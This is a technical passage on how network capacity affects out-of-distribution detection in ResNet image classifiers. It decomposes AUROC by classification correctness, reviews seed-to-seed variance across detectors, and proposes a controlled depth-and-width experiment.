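A_correct is the AUROC when only correctly classified ID images count as ID, and A_incorrect is the AUROC when only misclassified ones do. The identity is exact for any detection score. Suppose the network in the earlier eight-image example misclassifies only the ID image that scores 0.60. The other three ID images are ranked correctly in 11 of their 12 comparisons with OOD images, and the misclassified image is ranked correctly in 2 of 4. AUROC is then 0.75 × 91.67% + 0.25 × 50%, which is 81.25%, as before.

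Humblot-Renaux and colleagues drew attention to this split, and Krumpl and colleagues applied it to their 56 ResNet-50s. The table gives their averages for three detectors. The last column shows what the identity implies if both terms stay fixed while accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, about the accuracies of the older torchvision ResNet-18 and ResNet-152.

| Detector | A_correct (%) | A_incorrect (%) | Difference | Implied gain in AUROC |
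|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 23.02 | 1.84 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The gain is the difference between the two terms multiplied by 0.08. It comes to about 1.8 points for MSP, 0.4 for the k-nearest-neighbour score and nothing for GRAM. This is an illustration, not a measured effect of size, because all 56 networks are the same size and a larger network would probably change both terms.

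Keeping the terms fixed in the illustration also means assuming that images the network newly classifies correctly take on the scores typical of correct ones. AUROC depends only on the scores, so if those images keep their old scores, AUROC stays the same and the two terms shift to compensate. The assumption is plausible for MSP, whose scores distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 84.75%. For GRAM the figure was 50.03%, so its scores hardly depend on whether the prediction is right.

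The identity also implies that if A_correct and A_incorrect stay fixed, AUROC can't rise by more points than accuracy does, because the two terms can't differ by more than 100 points. Any larger gain requires changes in the scores themselves, and smaller gains often do too. When Ben Ammar and colleagues widened ResNet-18, AUROC with MSP against CIFAR-100 rose by 4.16 points while accuracy rose by about six. For accuracy alone to produce this, A_correct would have to exceed A_incorrect by about 67 points, and misclassified ID images would outscore OOD images less than one time in five. That is implausible for MSP, so the wider network probably scored images better within each group.

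Results from the 56 ResNet-50s support the same conclusion. Averaged over the detectors, the two terms differed by roughly 10 points. Accuracy rose by 21.6 points from the most strongly adversarial recipe to the standard one, and average AUROC rose by 18.5. If the terms had stayed fixed, the identity would account for only about 2 of those 18.5 points. Krumpl and colleagues found that both terms rose and then fell as accuracy increased. The rank correlation between them was 0.87, so recipes that helped with correctly classified images mostly helped with misclassified ones as well.

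For any two networks, one can divide the whole difference in AUROC exactly:

change in AUROC = (change in a) × (average A_correct − average A_incorrect) + (average a) × (change in A_correct) + (1 − average a) × (change in A_incorrect)

Each average is over the two networks. Suppose that accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, A_correct from 90% to 91% and A_incorrect from 68% to 70%. AUROC then rises by 2.98 points, of which 1.72 come from classifying more images correctly and 1.26 from better scores within the correct and incorrect groups. Researchers who compare network sizes could report these parts without training more networks.

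### Total and direct effects

The division above describes the improvement in scores but does not show what caused it. Better features may raise accuracy and also raise the scores of images that the network already classified correctly. Capacity affects detection through accuracy, but it may also affect detection in other ways.

The total effect of network size on out-of-distribution detection includes all the ways size affects detection, including through accuracy. The direct effect is what remains if accuracy stays constant. Suppose a larger network gains 8 points of accuracy and 3 points of AUROC, and each point of accuracy raises AUROC by 0.2 points. Then 1.6 points of the AUROC gain come through accuracy and 1.4 are direct.

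For an engineer choosing between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, the total effect of capacity is usually the relevant one, because the extra accuracy comes with the larger network. Controlling for accuracy would subtract a benefit that the engineer gets. The direct effect matters to someone who could reach the same accuracy with a smaller network, or who wants to know why larger networks detect out-of-distribution inputs better.

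However, the effect of a one-point gain in accuracy on detection depends on the training recipe. The direct effect of capacity therefore has a clear meaning only if the researcher specifies how the smaller network matched the larger one's accuracy.

Holding accuracy constant can make capacity appear to have a direct effect on detection when it has none. In a mixed collection of pretrained networks, a small network that is as accurate as a large one has often been trained with a more elaborate recipe. If that recipe includes mixup or label smoothing, it may make the small network worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and the large network's advantage will then appear to come from its size.

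### Matched pairs, early stopping and regression

Researchers can compare pairs of networks that differ in size but have the same accuracy and training recipe. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained such a pair for another purpose in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed between copies. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, and WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, has 36.5 million.

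One copy of WRN-28-10 was slightly less accurate than one copy of the smaller ResNet-18 (93.54% compared with 93.60%), but it had a higher AUROC with MSP on all three datasets. On SVHN, its AUROC was 94.01%, compared with 86.00% for ResNet-18. The figures were 90.95% and 88.31% on Textures, and 88.12% and 87.55% on Places365.

This is some evidence of a direct effect, but the matched networks also differ in other ways. WRN-28-10 has three stages instead of four and a feature vector of 640 numbers instead of 512, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of width or depth. This copy of WRN-28-10 was also unusually inaccurate for its size, perhaps by chance, and the two accuracies might not match on another test set. Matching the average accuracy of many copies is safer than comparing two single networks, which Roady and colleagues may have done.

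Early stopping offers more control over the match, because both networks can have the same block type and recipe. A researcher trains the larger network only until it reaches the smaller one's accuracy, so the two differ in training time. Class clusters keep tightening late in training, and Harun and colleagues found that stronger neural collapse goes with better detection. Stopping early could therefore worsen the larger network's detection for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Its learning rate may also still be high, since many schedules reduce it only towards the end.

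The choice of when to stop training also adds noise to AUROC. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, computed AUROC after every epoch. Late in training, accuracy hardly changed, but AUROC on SVHN fluctuated enough to change which detector was best. AUROC was much steadier when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were used as each other's OOD sets. Averaging AUROC over several neighbouring epochs would reduce this noise.

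Regression uses all the networks instead of selected pairs. A simple version is

AUROC = b₀ + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × accuracy + error

where b₁ estimates the direct effect of size. This works badly when accuracy follows size closely, as it often does among ResNets. If the correlation between log(parameters) and accuracy is r, the uncertainty in b₁ is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two were unrelated. That factor is 3.2 for r = 0.95 and 7.1 for r = 0.99. The formula also assumes straight-line relationships, which a dip near the interpolation threshold would violate.

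The remedy is to include networks whose accuracy varies for reasons other than size, but each way of varying accuracy introduces another difference between the networks. Changing the training recipe can alter the logits directly. Wrong labels scatter the class clusters, and a smaller training set lowers the capacity at which the network fits all its images. Training copies of a network from different random starts avoids these problems, but their accuracy varies too little to help much. The standard deviation of accuracy among Fang and colleagues' ResNet-18s was about 0.2 percentage points, roughly the sampling error from a test set of 10,000 images. Noise in measured accuracy also tends to shrink b₂, so the regression attributes some of accuracy's effect to size.

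### Variation between copies of one network

Fang and colleagues trained ten copies of each network, so their results also show how much chance could distort a comparison of sizes. They trained both networks the same way, using stochastic gradient descent for 150 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Typical accuracy was about 93.6% for ResNet-18 and 94.1% for WRN-28-10. The table gives the average AUROC (in %) and standard deviation over the ten copies. The last column gives the number of pairs, out of 100 possible, in which the ResNet-18 copy beat the WRN-28-10 copy.

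| Detector | OOD set | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | ResNet-18 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | SVHN | 86.51 ± 2.53 | 93.87 ± 1.37 | 0 |
| MSP | Textures | 88.58 ± 0.66 | 89.75 ± 1.35 | 27 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | SVHN | 92.22 ± 1.84 | 96.46 ± 0.63 | 0 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | Textures | 92.73 ± 0.36 | 94.15 ± 0.98 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 93.56 ± 3.45 | 97.30 ± 3.94 | 11 |
| Mahalanobis | Textures | 79.59 ± 11.63 | 92.46 ± 3.18 | 11 |

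The larger network had the higher average for all five detectors on all five OOD sets that Fang and colleagues used with CIFAR-10. With MSP on SVHN, its average was 7.4 points higher (95% confidence interval about 5.4 to 9.3). Accuracy differed by about half a point, so under the identity, the larger share of correctly classified images could have added at most half a point. Nearly all of the gain must have come from changes in the scores.

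A researcher with only one copy of each network would have had a 27% chance of finding the smaller one better on Textures with MSP. With Mahalanobis distance, the smaller network was still better on Textures in 11 of the 100 pairs, even though the larger network's average was almost 13 points higher, because AUROC ranged from 57.90% to 94.04% among the ten ResNet-18s.

AUROC varied less between copies of an ImageNet network when the detection score used the network's outputs. Across five ResNet-50s with accuracies between 74.65% and 74.86%, the standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.1 and 0.7 points for MSP, ODIN and energy, depending on the OOD set. It reached 1.7 points for GradNorm, 8.5 for Mahalanobis distance and 11.5 for RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features before computing the energy score.

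These figures can be used to judge whether the gains from size reported elsewhere exceed chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than 1.4 points. The gains of 1.5 to 2.1 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 with four output scores are therefore probably more than chance, if those networks vary as little as Fang and colleagues' did. A gain of the same size with GradNorm or Mahalanobis distance would be weak evidence that size helps. Thresholded measures vary more. FPR95 with MSP had a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points across the five ResNet-50s, nearly as large as the change in ViM's DER99 between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

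Fang and colleagues also tested whether a larger network is the best use of extra parameters. They averaged the logits or features of three ResNet-18s, which together have about 33.5 million parameters, and compared the result with a single WRN-28-10. With MSP, the WRN-28-10 was better on SVHN (93.87% against 88.48%), while the combined ResNet-18s were slightly better on Textures (90.59% against 89.75%) and Places365 (89.32% against 88.93%). The arrangement of parameters, within one network or across several, can therefore matter as much as their number.

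### Larger swings with feature-based detectors

Szyc and colleagues found still more variation between copies. Their ten copies of a ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had an average accuracy of 92.73% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

| Detector | AUROC on SVHN (%) | AUROC on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 85.87 ± 0.42 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 87.74 ± 0.42 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 64.27 ± 7.68 |
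| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 63.94 ± 6.84 |

Szyc and colleagues found that the AUROC of the k-nearest-neighbour score on SVHN differed by 50 points between the best and worst copies. Depending on the seed, the score was either the best or the worst of the seven detectors they tried. They suggest that feature-based detectors have too little data, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and their ResNet produced about 2,000 features.

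If that is right, the longer feature vectors of bottleneck networks could make results noisier for the larger networks in a size comparison. But Fang and colleagues also used a different training recipe for their ResNet-18s, on which the k-nearest-neighbour score was much steadier. And Mahalanobis distance was usually steadier on their WRN-28-10 than on ResNet-18, even though WRN-28-10 has more features.

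Collecting more OOD images would not solve the problem. When Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 10,000 OOD images, AUROC had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points across the samples. The choice of measure matters more. On CIFAR-100 with MSP, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.52 points across their ten seeds, more than three times that of AUROC.

### Networks with almost the same name

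Szyc and colleagues also trained three public versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs in %.

| Version | Accuracy | Maximum logit, SVHN | k-nearest-neighbour, SVHN | Maximum logit, CIFAR-100 | k-nearest-neighbour, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 94.50 | 88.99 | 92.54 | 88.20 | 86.37 |
| Type 1 | 93.64 | 80.05 | 93.61 | 86.78 | 88.58 |
| Type 2 | 92.91 | 70.13 | 88.94 | 84.12 | 86.90 |

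With the maximum logit, AUROC on SVHN differed by almost 19 points between versions whose accuracies differed by 1.6 points. The ranking of detectors also changed. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit did better than the k-nearest-neighbour score on type 0 but worse on the other two types.

One of the implementation differences that Szyc and colleagues present as small may be large. The code behind type 2 follows the original ResNet design for CIFAR, in which a ResNet-110 starts with 16 channels and has about 1.7 million parameters. A ResNet-101 that starts with 64 channels has more than 40 million. If they kept the usual widths, the comparison between types 0 and 2 partly tests width, and the extra width helped the maximum logit a great deal but did not help the k-nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100. They describe one network of each type, so chance may account for some of the difference. Readers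 can't tell from a name such as "ResNet-101" how large a network is after someone has adapted it to small images.

### Settings that suit one size better than another

Experiments on size usually give every network the same learning rate and schedule, but the best learning rate may change with depth or width. A shared setting that suits a ResNet-18 could leave a much deeper network undertrained and make it look worse at detection. It is easy to choose settings that lower accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the usual ImageNet learning rate of 0.1 but with batches of 1,000 images, and accuracy was about 74.8%. The older torchvision ResNet-50, trained with the same learning rate and batches of 256, reached 76.1%, and the difference in batch size is a likely reason for the gap.

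Training every network size with the same recipe shows the effect of enlarging a network and changing nothing else. Tuning the recipe separately for each size comes closer to measuring the effect of capacity, because each network is then judged on what it can achieve.

Detectors also have settings, and a value chosen on one network may not suit another. If a wider network's features are half as large, a ReAct clipping level chosen on the narrower network will remove much less, and ReAct may appear to benefit less from width than it would after retuning. The number of neighbours in the k-nearest-neighbour score and the number of main directions in ViM could cause the same problem.

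Roady and colleagues tuned their detectors on images of random noise so that the settings would not favour any OOD test set. But noise is a poor guide to near-OOD images. ODIN separated noise from ImageNet almost perfectly, so many different settings may have looked equally good. MSP, the maximum logit and energy have no settings in their basic form, so detector tuning can't explain gains measured with them, such as WRN-28-10's gains with MSP and energy.

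### An experiment that would isolate capacity

A decisive experiment would vary both depth and width within one family of networks. For CIFAR-10, suitable networks would have one, two or four simple residual blocks in each of four stages, and start with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 channels. All 15 sizes, including the standard ResNet-18, would use the same block type, so changes in depth would not be confounded with a switch to bottleneck blocks. All networks would train on the same correctly labelled images, with the same augmentation and without mixup or label smoothing.

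For each network size, the researchers would choose the learning rate, weight decay and length of training by accuracy on held-out ID images. They should not use detection results for this, because that could tune some sizes to the OOD sets. They would also train each size once with the settings of the standard ResNet-18, to see how much of any size effect depends on tuning.

The number of copies depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two sizes at the usual 5% significance level, the number of copies of each must be about

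n = 16 × (s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation between copies. For a difference of one point, this gives 4 copies if s is 0.5 and 100 copies if s is 2.5, the value for ResNet-18 on SVHN with MSP. Ten copies per size would be a reasonable compromise. They could reveal differences of about half a point with MSP on CIFAR-100, if s is 0.42 as in Szyc and colleagues' ResNets, but only differences above 3 points on SVHN. A trend across the whole grid would be easier to detect, since it draws on all 150 networks.

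Training the grid would take a moderate amount of computation. Fang and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 in about four hours on a single consumer graphics card. The largest network in the grid needs slightly less computation than a WRN-28-10, so 150 networks would take at most about 25 days on one such card, plus the time for tuning. An ImageNet version would need far more computation, since one ResNet-50 took them 49 hours on four data-centre cards. A smaller grid on 100 ImageNet classes could test whether the results extend to larger images.

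The detectors should include MSP, energy, the k-nearest-neighbour score, Mahalanobis distance, ViM and GRAM, because they use different parts of the network. Researchers should tune any settings separately for each network size, on OOD images kept out of the test. They should also compute the feature-based scores a second time after reducing every feature vector to 64 numbers, the length in the narrowest networks. If a gain from width disappears after this step, it probably came from the longer feature vector. The OOD sets should include near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and far-OOD images from SVHN and Textures.

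For every network, the researchers would report accuracy, AUROC, A_correct and A_incorrect. The change in average AUROC across the grid gives the total effect of depth and width. To estimate a direct effect, they could compare sizes whose average accuracies match under the same kind of tuning, such as a narrow network with four blocks per stage and a wider one with a single block. If networks of matched accuracy but different size had the same AUROC with every detector, accuracy would be enough to explain the gains from size. If the wider network were consistently better, width would have an advantage over depth that accuracy doesn't capture. As a check, they could retrain the more accurate sizes on fewer images so that accuracy matched across more of the grid. A difference that appeared in both comparisons would be hard to attribute to the method of matching.
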